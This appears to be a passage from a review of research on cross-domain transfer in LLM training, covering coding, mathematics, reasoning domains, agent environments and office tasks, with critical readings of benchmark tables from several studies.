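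| Fine-tuning data | 32-billion-parameter model | 235-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 25.0 |
| 48,000 software records | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| 291 terminal records | 32.4 | 39.5 |
| Both | 38.9 | 46.1 |

Coding practice carried over to terminal work. The software records more than doubled the smaller model's score, but added only 3.6 points, or about three tasks, to the larger one's. The 291 terminal records, a tiny fraction of the data, helped both models much more. Training on the software records first and then the terminal ones added about another 6.5 points for each model.

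The software stage, which Lin and colleagues call pretraining, was supervised fine-tuning on complete records of agents at work, so the experiment provides little evidence about what ordinary code in pretraining does. The two kinds of work it covers are also closely related, since terminal tasks often involve software projects.

There is less evidence about whether code in pretraining helps with work unrelated to software. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models pretrained with and without code and found that code also improved reasoning in ordinary language. The models were small by current standards, and the tests were short questions that didn't require an agent. Qwen's tendency to solve mathematics problems in Python also suggests that code can help outside programming, but the study of this tendency didn't remove code from Qwen's pretraining to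 check. The benefit for a task like negotiating a contract could be much smaller, or limited to the parts that an agent can turn into a program.

### Records of how people work

Most text on the web is the result of somebody's work and leaves out how they did it. A model can train on thousands of finished contracts and annual reports that don't show which files the lawyer opened first, what the accountant checked twice, or why somebody abandoned an earlier version. An agent has to take these steps itself. Instructions and tutorials describe some of them, but usually for cases where everything goes to plan.

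Software is an exception because programmers use version control, which saves each change to a project with a message explaining it. Xiaomi included these histories in MiMo-V2-Flash's pretraining data, along with issues and pull requests, partly to help the model connect information across long stretches of text. The same material also improves programming later, when it supplies tasks for reinforcement learning.

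Lin and colleagues point out that version control tracks code but not the computer it runs on. Developers working on the same code each have different libraries and settings, and nobody keeps a public history of how these break and get repaired. Projects often include a Dockerfile, a list of commands that sets up a working environment, but it rarely has a detailed history of its own. Lin and colleagues believe this is why large collections of coding tasks appeared well before comparable collections of terminal tasks. For Terminal-Bench, 93 contributors wrote 229 tasks by hand.

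To produce tasks automatically, Lin and colleagues had an agent create the missing history by breaking a working system until some of the project's tests failed. In one case, the agent damaged two system libraries so that some basic commands stopped working. Another agent then had to repair the system. The method produced 1,655 tasks from 29 projects, and Lin and colleagues used 291 records of successful repairs for fine-tuning.

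The method relies on the project's tests, and spreadsheets and contracts usually have none. Any version history also leaves out most of what an agent has to learn, including the searches, reading and failed attempts between saved versions. For those steps, developers of coding agents also depend on records that agents produce themselves, such as the 48,000 in this experiment.

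## How far training in one reasoning domain helps others

If skill carries over freely between domains, a developer can train a model mostly on mathematics and coding and still have it read tables or draft letters well. Researchers have mostly tested this on problems where the model writes one response and a grader scores it. In these tests the model has no environment to act in, so the results may not hold for agents.

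### The GURU experiment

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a dataset of 92,000 problems from six domains: competition mathematics, programming, university-level science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems are mostly puzzles with many interlocking clues. In the simulation problems, the model predicts the output of a short program without running it, or works out which input produced a given output. The table problems are questions about figures in tables with several levels of headings.

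In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train six copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, each on 3,000 problems from a different domain, and a seventh copy on all 18,000 problems. Training in other domains raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain. Results for the 32-billion-parameter version were similar, except that training in other domains also raised table scores modestly.

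Within each domain, training in other domains helped most on the easier tests. It raised scores much more on MATH-500 than on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and much more on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, than on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems.

The copy trained on all six domains did about as well in each domain as that domain's specialist, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that the domains interfered little with one another. The mixture contained all 3,000 problems from each specialist's set plus 15,000 others, so the result doesn't show that a copy could do as well with a sixth as many problems from each domain. Cheng and colleagues also kept the version of each copy with the best average across all the tests, which may not have been a specialist's best version in its own domain.

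A second experiment varied the difficulty of the practice problems. One copy trained on mathematics problems of all levels, and another on a filtered set of mostly harder ones.

| Test | All levels | Mostly harder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (mathematics competition) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
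| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder table questions) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems made the model better at mathematics and worse at easy tests in other domains. The table shows each copy's best score within 200 updates. With harder problems, accuracy collapsed on HumanEval after about 100 updates and on HiTab after about 150, so the final losses were probably larger than the table shows. The 5.9-point gain on AIME is less certain because it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

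### What the Zebra scores measure

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model, GURU-7B, on the whole dataset and compared it with three models that others had trained from the same base model. Two had been trained on mathematics and the third mainly on science and technical subjects. On Zebra puzzles, where the model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns, GURU-7B scored 39.4, the mathematics models 1.0 and 0.6, and the science model 0.07.

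These scores are too low to measure logical skill. The test gives partial credit, and GURU's training puzzles have at least ten positions to fill. If the test puzzles are about that size, a model that arranged ten people at random would place one correctly on average and score about 10. The other models probably gave most of their answers in a form the grader couldn't read, or ran out of space before answering.

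The choice of tests may also exaggerate how much some domains need their own data. In the experiment with 3,000 problems per domain, every logic, simulation and table test came from the same dataset or puzzle generator as some of the training problems, but HumanEval and the main science test came from elsewhere. The comparison with GURU-7B includes a few simulation and table tests from other sources.

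| Test | GURU-7B | Best of the other three | Same source as practice problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | 15.6 | 7.1 | Yes |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 | Yes |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 44.9 | 38.1 | Yes |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs (simulation) | 61.7 | 69.4 | No |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs (simulation) | 71.3 | 65.9 | No |
| FinQA (tables) | 34.7 | 37.6 | No |

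GURU-7B scores highest on all four tests that share a source with its training problems, but on only one of the three that don't. A model trained on mathematics scores highest on the other two. Some of the apparent benefit of training in a domain may therefore come from practice with a particular dataset's style of question and answer.

The same problem affects GURU's evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. On AIME, the 7B base model caught up with GURU-7B at 64 attempts per problem, which suggests training had mainly made existing skills more reliable. The 32B base model never caught up. On Zebra puzzles, training extended what both sizes could solve, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of new ability. But a base model that can't write its answer in the required form will fail however often it tries. The results also depended on sampling settings, and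 allowing more varied answers improved the trained models' scores when they had many attempts.

### Whether pretraining explains the pattern

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science benefit from training in other domains because pretraining covered them heavily, so almost any practice can bring out what the model already knows. They didn't measure how much text on each domain Qwen2.5 had seen, but the idea is plausible. In an experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, a model needed some pretraining on a new kind of story before practice could carry its skill over. Differences in difficulty and answer format could also explain why some domains benefit more. Format can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B model improved little on GURU's table problems after training in other domains, even though they ask for a boxed answer, as the mathematics problems do.

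The pattern also appears in a newer model. *When Domains Interact* trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems are about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles include 36 other kinds of problem. The table shows gains in percentage points between the first and last training steps.

| Practised | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
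|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve performance on puzzles. *When Domains Interact* attributes this difference to pretraining, but acknowledges that it didn't separate pretraining from other causes.

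The mathematics and science gains are hard to interpret because the starting scores are so low. The copies began at 36% to 42% on MATH-500, and mathematics practice raised one to 66.3%. But *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for the same model before any training. In science, the copies began at 8% to 11% on a four-choice test, where guessing gets 25%. The copy that practised mathematics ended at 19.6%, still below guessing. Much of this improvement probably comes from the model learning to answer in the expected form. The logic result is harder to dismiss, because the model could already solve about a fifth of those problems and only logic practice raised its score to 97.7%.

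Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on up to 1,000 problems per domain, taken from the same sources as GURU except in science. They found more transfer to simulation than the GURU results would suggest. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Training on mathematics was among the least helpful for other domains. Yang and colleagues also point to pretraining, suggesting that the model has already practised mathematics so much that more of it only sharpens a specialized skill. Researchers therefore use heavy pretraining to explain both why mathematics gains from training in other domains and why training in mathematics helps those domains little. Both explanations could be true, but testing either would require a model whose pretraining data researchers can count and change.

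Mixing domains also worked well in the two studies newer than GURU. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, random practice across all six domains beat practice in any single domain on every target. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, while specialists trained on only one of these domains scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% in their own. Training on the domains one after another was riskier. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 78.2% in mathematics, 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic.

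These replications use newer but smaller models. The largest model in the controlled experiments described here, GURU's, has 32 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds at the size of a leading commercial model.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, compared two starting points for training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its "instruct" version, which developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained copies of each on mathematics, code or puzzles with the same algorithm, but the amount of training varied because the datasets, response lengths and numbers of passes through the data differed. MBPP is another test of writing short Python programs, and Knights is a test of solving puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

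| Starting model | Practised | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base | Mathematics | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base | Code | 50.8 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruct | Nothing | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct | Mathematics | 72.6 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct | Code | 72.0 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

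Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps models solve puzzles but often makes them worse at coding. Training on code mostly helped the instruct model in other domains, but made the base model worse at mathematics and Knights-and-Knaves puzzles.

Mathematics practice raised the base model's Zebra score from 0.3 to 21.5, which seems to contradict GURU, where mathematics-trained models scored about 1 or less. But the instruct model scored 31.5 without any of this practice, and practising code, which has little to do with logic grids, raised the base model's score to 31.2. Most likely, the base model could already solve parts of the puzzles but couldn't present its answers properly, and several kinds of practice fixed that. The two studies also used different Zebra tests and prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

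The damage to coding may have a similar cause. After mathematics training, the base model's score rose by 12 points on HumanEval and fell by 26 on MBPP, although both tests ask for short Python programs. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on a copy of the base model trained on Knights puzzles. On MBPP, it scored 51.8 with the template used in training, which was 13 points below the base model. It scored 64.4 with the standard Qwen template, almost the same as the base model, and 3.0 with no template. On Zebra puzzles, the same three prompts gave scores of 30.7, 0.6 and 16.2. Differences this large can hide almost any effect of training in another domain, or be mistaken for one.

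*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports transfer after training a model to produce counterexamples, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning, although neither stage used problems from that test. According to the paper, part of the gain came from learning the answer format, which the original model rarely followed. The 10 points gained during reinforcement learning are better evidence of transfer, because fine-tuning had already taught the format.

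Mixing domains caused more interference in Li and colleagues' experiments than in GURU. Their base model averaged 62.0 on the two puzzle tests after training only on puzzles, but 49.7 after training on mathematics, code and puzzles together. Still, the three-domain mixture had the best overall average, at 56.6, compared with 50.9 for the best pair of domains. Training on mathematics and puzzles without code lowered the coding average from 67.5 to 44.9, though some of that loss may again be due to the format.

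### Whether mathematics improves general ability

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most that did well at mathematics had not improved similarly in other domains. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size, data and architecture.

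To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and fine-tuned another on correct solutions from a larger model that reasoned at length before answering.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
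| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning questions) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in science and programming but barely changed it on medical questions or instruction following. Fine-tuning improved mathematics by a similar amount but reduced performance on other tasks much more. The programming gain conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics often hurts coding, but the models and tests were different.

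Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index. They calculate each test's gain as a percentage of its starting score, average these gains within each group of tests, and divide each other group's average by the average for mathematics. An index of 100 means the two average gains are equal. For the other reasoning tests, the reinforcement learning copy has an index of 79.6. Most of this comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, which counts as a gain of 511%. The 15-point gain on GPQA counts as 35%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15.

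The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. The mathematics average of a third copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions, rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, but its index was 741.5. Scores on individual tests are a better guide, although the low starting scores on ACPBench and CoQA may be another sign of trouble with the answer format.

The changes inside the models fit the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to the original than fine-tuning does. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used linking words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning changed the frequency of many more words, including ones unrelated to the task.

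### Problems with answers and open-ended requests

Most of these experiments vary the problems but keep the same kind of reward. Yin and colleagues varied both. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of updates. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

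One reward came from a checker that compared the final answer with a known answer, and the other from a reward model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. Chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them. AlpacaEval measures open-ended quality as the share of responses that another model prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
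|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did, and it improved open-ended answers much more. Changing the reward made little difference with the mathematics prompts, but with the web questions the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval, probably because those questions leave more room for answers to differ in quality. The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B-Base and with a second judge.

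It is less clear that the model was learning to reason better. Yin and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 errors and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while format errors were rare throughout. But they counted endless repetition and garbled output as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer responses of that kind. Format clearly mattered for coding. The model scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the mathematics prompts and 81.1% after five, and practice on competition problems is unlikely to have taught it that much Python.

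Results from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, support this doubt. Its HumanEval score started at 54.9% and ended between 54.3% and 56.7% with every tested combination of prompts and reward. Its AlpacaEval score still rose from 20.8% to 35.1% after training on chat, compared with 23.3% after training on mathematics with a checker. The coding gains seen in base models may therefore be small in a model that already answers properly, while open-ended training still seems to help more with open-ended tasks.

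Chat practice is also closer to the other domains than it sounds. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, but 24% were about technology and computing. The reward model may also have learned to score correct answers higher, in which case it partly served as a checker.

Training on mathematics could also undo some of the gains from chat training. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat copy further on mathematics with the checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training on equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, all scored by the reward model, gave 54.0%. Much office work, like the chat requests, has no single right answer. If performance on it responds to training in the same way, training on problems with checkable answers will only partly substitute for training on the work itself.

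## How far training in one agent environment helps in others

An agent has more to learn than a model that answers a question in one response. It has to learn which actions an environment accepts, what its outputs mean and when to stop. Some of this knowledge applies only to that environment, so practice may carry over less between environments than between types of reasoning problems.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in each of five text environments, then tested every copy in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search tool. TextCraft is a Minecraft crafting game, ALFWorld is a household with objects to find and use, and BabyAI is a grid world that the agent moves around in.

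### From easy tasks to hard ones

Skill carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones within the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before training. They trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. The table shows both copies' scores on hard test tasks.

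| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced over 90% of the gain from training on hard tasks, probably because the model mostly lacked knowledge of the environment itself, which it can also learn from easy tasks. Easy tasks produced only about two-thirds of the gain in SearchQA, which has just two actions, searching and answering, and so has less of this knowledge to learn.

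This is useful for a developer whose model fails nearly every attempt at some kind of office work. Training on easier tasks in the same software may raise the pass rate on the harder ones enough for the model to learn from them. In TextCraft, training on easy tasks and then hard ones brought the hard-task score to 64.0, higher than training on either kind alone.

### From one environment to another

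Training helped much less in new environments. The next table shows how many points each copy of the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost from its starting score.

| Practised | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
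| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the copies gained 41.5 points in the environment they practised in and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Fifteen of the 20 transfers in the table are positive, but more than half of the total gain from transfer comes from tests on BabyAI. Without those tests, the average transfer is 1.7 points.

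Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. In ALFWorld, by contrast, an agent that words a command wrongly gets no hint about how to correct it, because the environment returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the gain was even larger than in SearchQA itself. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the right item. Both environments reward good searching, which helps explain the gain, although training in WebShop added only 2.1 points in SearchQA.

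The largest loss was on WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on that list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list should have hurt that model too, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Their scores support their conclusion that the model keeps its old skill. The second round of training lowered its score in the first environment by an average of 2.0 points, and by 9.3 points in the worst case. Their other conclusion, that the model does at least as well in the second environment as a model trained only there, is doubtful. It did worse in 15 of the 20 pairs, and its score was 2.3 points lower on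 average across all pairs.

Training in all five environments also worked about equally well, whether in turn or mixed together. So a model can hold the skills from several environments at once, but learning one environment doesn't seem to make the next easier. For models of this size, a developer who wants an agent to work well in ten applications probably has to train it in nearly all ten.

### Which environments make better practice

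Developers can't build a copy of every application, so it would help to know which environments best prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

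The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so for their main comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mix of expert demonstrations from SciWorld and an earlier version's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of this fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning for 150 steps, each copy in one environment, and repeated every experiment three times.

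They compared the environments on two measures. "State information richness" is the average number of characters in what the agent sees at each step. "Planning complexity" is the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps, the maximum. The last column of the table averages the changes in the three environments the copy did not practise in.

| Practised | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average change elsewhere |
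|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores outside the practised environment fell, so the best environments here are the ones that lowered other scores the least. Xi and colleagues, however, found mostly gains, even for some of the same pairs of environments. Practice in ALFWorld raised their larger model's WebShop score by 5.7 points but lowered the Llama model's by 7.8. The Llama model had already trained on WebShop, so further training could weaken a recently learned skill. Differences between the Qwen and Llama families may also have contributed to the opposite results.

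SciWorld and Sokoban, which caused the smallest losses, score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop and ALFWorld each score low on one. But with only four environments, many other properties could explain the order. For instance, training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain as well as the largest losses, so learning more might simply mean forgetting more. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban copy for twice as long. It gained 68.4 points in Sokoban and lost an average of 4.7 elsewhere, still less than the ALFWorld copy lost. Realism doesn't explain the order either, since ALFWorld's household is more lifelike than Sokoban's box puzzle but caused larger losses.

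The measure of planning is questionable. Because each failure counts as 50 steps, the average depends mostly on how often the starting model fails. That model solved 14.1% of Sokoban tasks and 38.3% of WebShop tasks. If it did about as well in the attempts used for the measurement, failures alone account for about 43 of the 44.0 steps in Sokoban and about 31 of the 33.9 in WebShop. Ranking the four environments by "planning complexity" gives the same order as ranking them by the model's failure rate. Training on tasks that the model usually fails might therefore do less damage for reasons that have little to do with planning.

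The measure of information has better support because Liu and colleagues changed it directly. In about half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. After training in WebShop with these distractions, the model scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 after ordinary WebShop training and 21.9 before training. Its Sokoban and SciWorld scores also improved by 2.8 and 1.7 points. When the model was trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban instead, the distractions helped by only a little over a point on average.

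Adding irrelevant text makes each step longer without adding information the agent needs. The experiment therefore suggests that agents benefit from learning to ignore clutter, which is a narrower skill than handling rich information. Liu and colleagues also suggest showing a WebShop page on a screen in the ALFWorld household. An agent trained this way could do better in WebShop partly because it had already seen WebShop pages.

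### Reasoning and mid-training

In these experiments the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off, the copy trained in Sokoban gained 60.7 points there, compared with 35.7 with reasoning. But it did worse in other environments, scoring 9.2 in ALFWorld instead of 20.0 and 7.8 in SciWorld instead of 13.0. The difference was largest for the copies trained in ALFWorld, which scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without.

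Liu and colleagues think that writing out reasoning keeps a model from relying on shortcuts that work in only one environment. This is plausible, but they turned off reasoning during testing as well as training, so some of the loss may come from acting in an unfamiliar environment without reasoning first. They could separate the two effects by turning reasoning on when they test the copies trained without it.

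Liu and colleagues treat the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning as a stand-in for mid-training. They compared the fine-tuned model with a version that had received only 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The table shows how each model's scores changed after training in another environment.

| Practised | Tested | In the fine-tuning data? | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
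|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

Fine-tuning made skills in the environments it covered harder to lose during later training, and skill in Sokoban easier to lose. The Sokoban effect is less certain because Sokoban is the only environment that fine-tuning didn't cover, and its scores are low throughout. If both effects hold for large models, the code-heavy mid-training at Xiaomi and IQuest Research may also help models keep their coding skill through later training on other work, while leaving office skills easier to lose.

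### Whether coding practice is general

Evidence from larger models comes mainly from developers. Xiaomi trained a coding agent with reinforcement learning in about 120,000 environments and reports that its scores also rose on other agent tasks, mathematics, programming problems and general reasoning. If training on coding helps this broadly, it matters less that developers concentrate on it. But Xiaomi doesn't compare it with an equal amount of training in search or office software, which might have helped more.

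DeepSeek's results are less favourable to coding. It took a supervised fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and trained it with reinforcement learning only on artificial general-agent tasks, such as the trip planning described earlier. Scores rose substantially on Tau2-Bench, the customer-service test, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, in which the model uses software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning on agent tasks covered only code and search, did not score higher on these three tests than the original fine-tuned version.

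The two companies tested different things, so both could be right. Xiaomi's list includes mathematics and reasoning, which earlier experiments found often improve after practice in other domains. DeepSeek tested only tool use. Xiaomi's coding tasks were also more varied and included command-line problems as well as the repository repairs that DeepSeek used.

The interface may be another reason. In DeepSeek's general tasks, the model calls purpose-built functions, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city, and the three tests also use function calls. A coding agent mostly runs commands and edits files. Some of the gain from general tasks could therefore come from practice calling functions, which repairing software doesn't provide.

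DeepSeek also ran its experiment with the model's reasoning turned off. In Meta's experiments, turning off reasoning usually made agents perform worse outside the environment they practised in. Coding practice might carry over better in a model that reasons before it acts, but nobody has tested this with DeepSeek's tasks.

DeepSeek compared two separately developed models, rather than two copies of the same model with equal amounts of training. Its result is good evidence that general-agent tasks help with tool use, but weaker evidence that coding tasks don't.

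### Transfer within coding

Coding covers many kinds of work, and practice at one kind may not help with another. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested this at Surge AI, which supplies training tasks, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 of the company's own tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes an existing code repository, and in the other 700 it produces a result through a terminal.

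They then tested the model in three harnesses, two of which were new to it. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Main difference from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Little; similar repository tasks | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Larger additions to software | 31.0 | 43.4 |
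| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, with internet access | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds that take hours; new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Kimi's gains carried over to new harnesses, whereas Xi and colleagues found that their agents often failed in new environments. The new harnesses still involve programming and running commands, so they resemble the training tasks more than household tasks resemble online shopping. Kimi is also more than a hundred times the size of the models in Xi and colleagues' study. It may already have been able to use most coding tools, so the training could focus on using them well.

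Some of the individual gains are uncertain. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five. The starting score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another organization's tests. On DeepSWE, Surge AI measured 26.5% for the untrained model, compared with the published 31.0%, so differences in set-up can change a score by several points.

Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, hardware and media as well as software, which suggests that practice can carry over to new subjects when the agent still works through the command line. But the study did not test ordinary office work. It shows that coding practice can improve a wide range of coding, which is a narrower claim than Xiaomi's.

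### Office practice and software tests

Transfer in the other direction is more directly relevant to the training mixture. An earlier example was a model that got better at software engineering after training without any software tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in detail. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other tools. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

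| Test | Relation to the training tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-back tasks | Same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Some of the same tools | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Tau2-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

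The gain was largest on tasks from the same collection and next largest on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with that collection. This is consistent with agents learning partly about the tools and partly something more general. Software repair is the clearest case of distant transfer, with about 42 more problems solved out of 731. Terminal-Bench 2 is less distant because the office collection included terminal tasks.

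On BFCL-V4, the model improved by about five points on the parts that require several turns or acting as an agent, but got slightly worse at some of the simpler function calls. This suggests that the training helped it manage long tasks more than it helped with individual calls.

It's hard to say how much of this came from reinforcement learning. The original Qwen model rarely solved the office tasks, so Mehta and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. It could have learned some of Kimi's general methods from those attempts, including ones that help with code. Testing the model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning would show how much each stage contributed.

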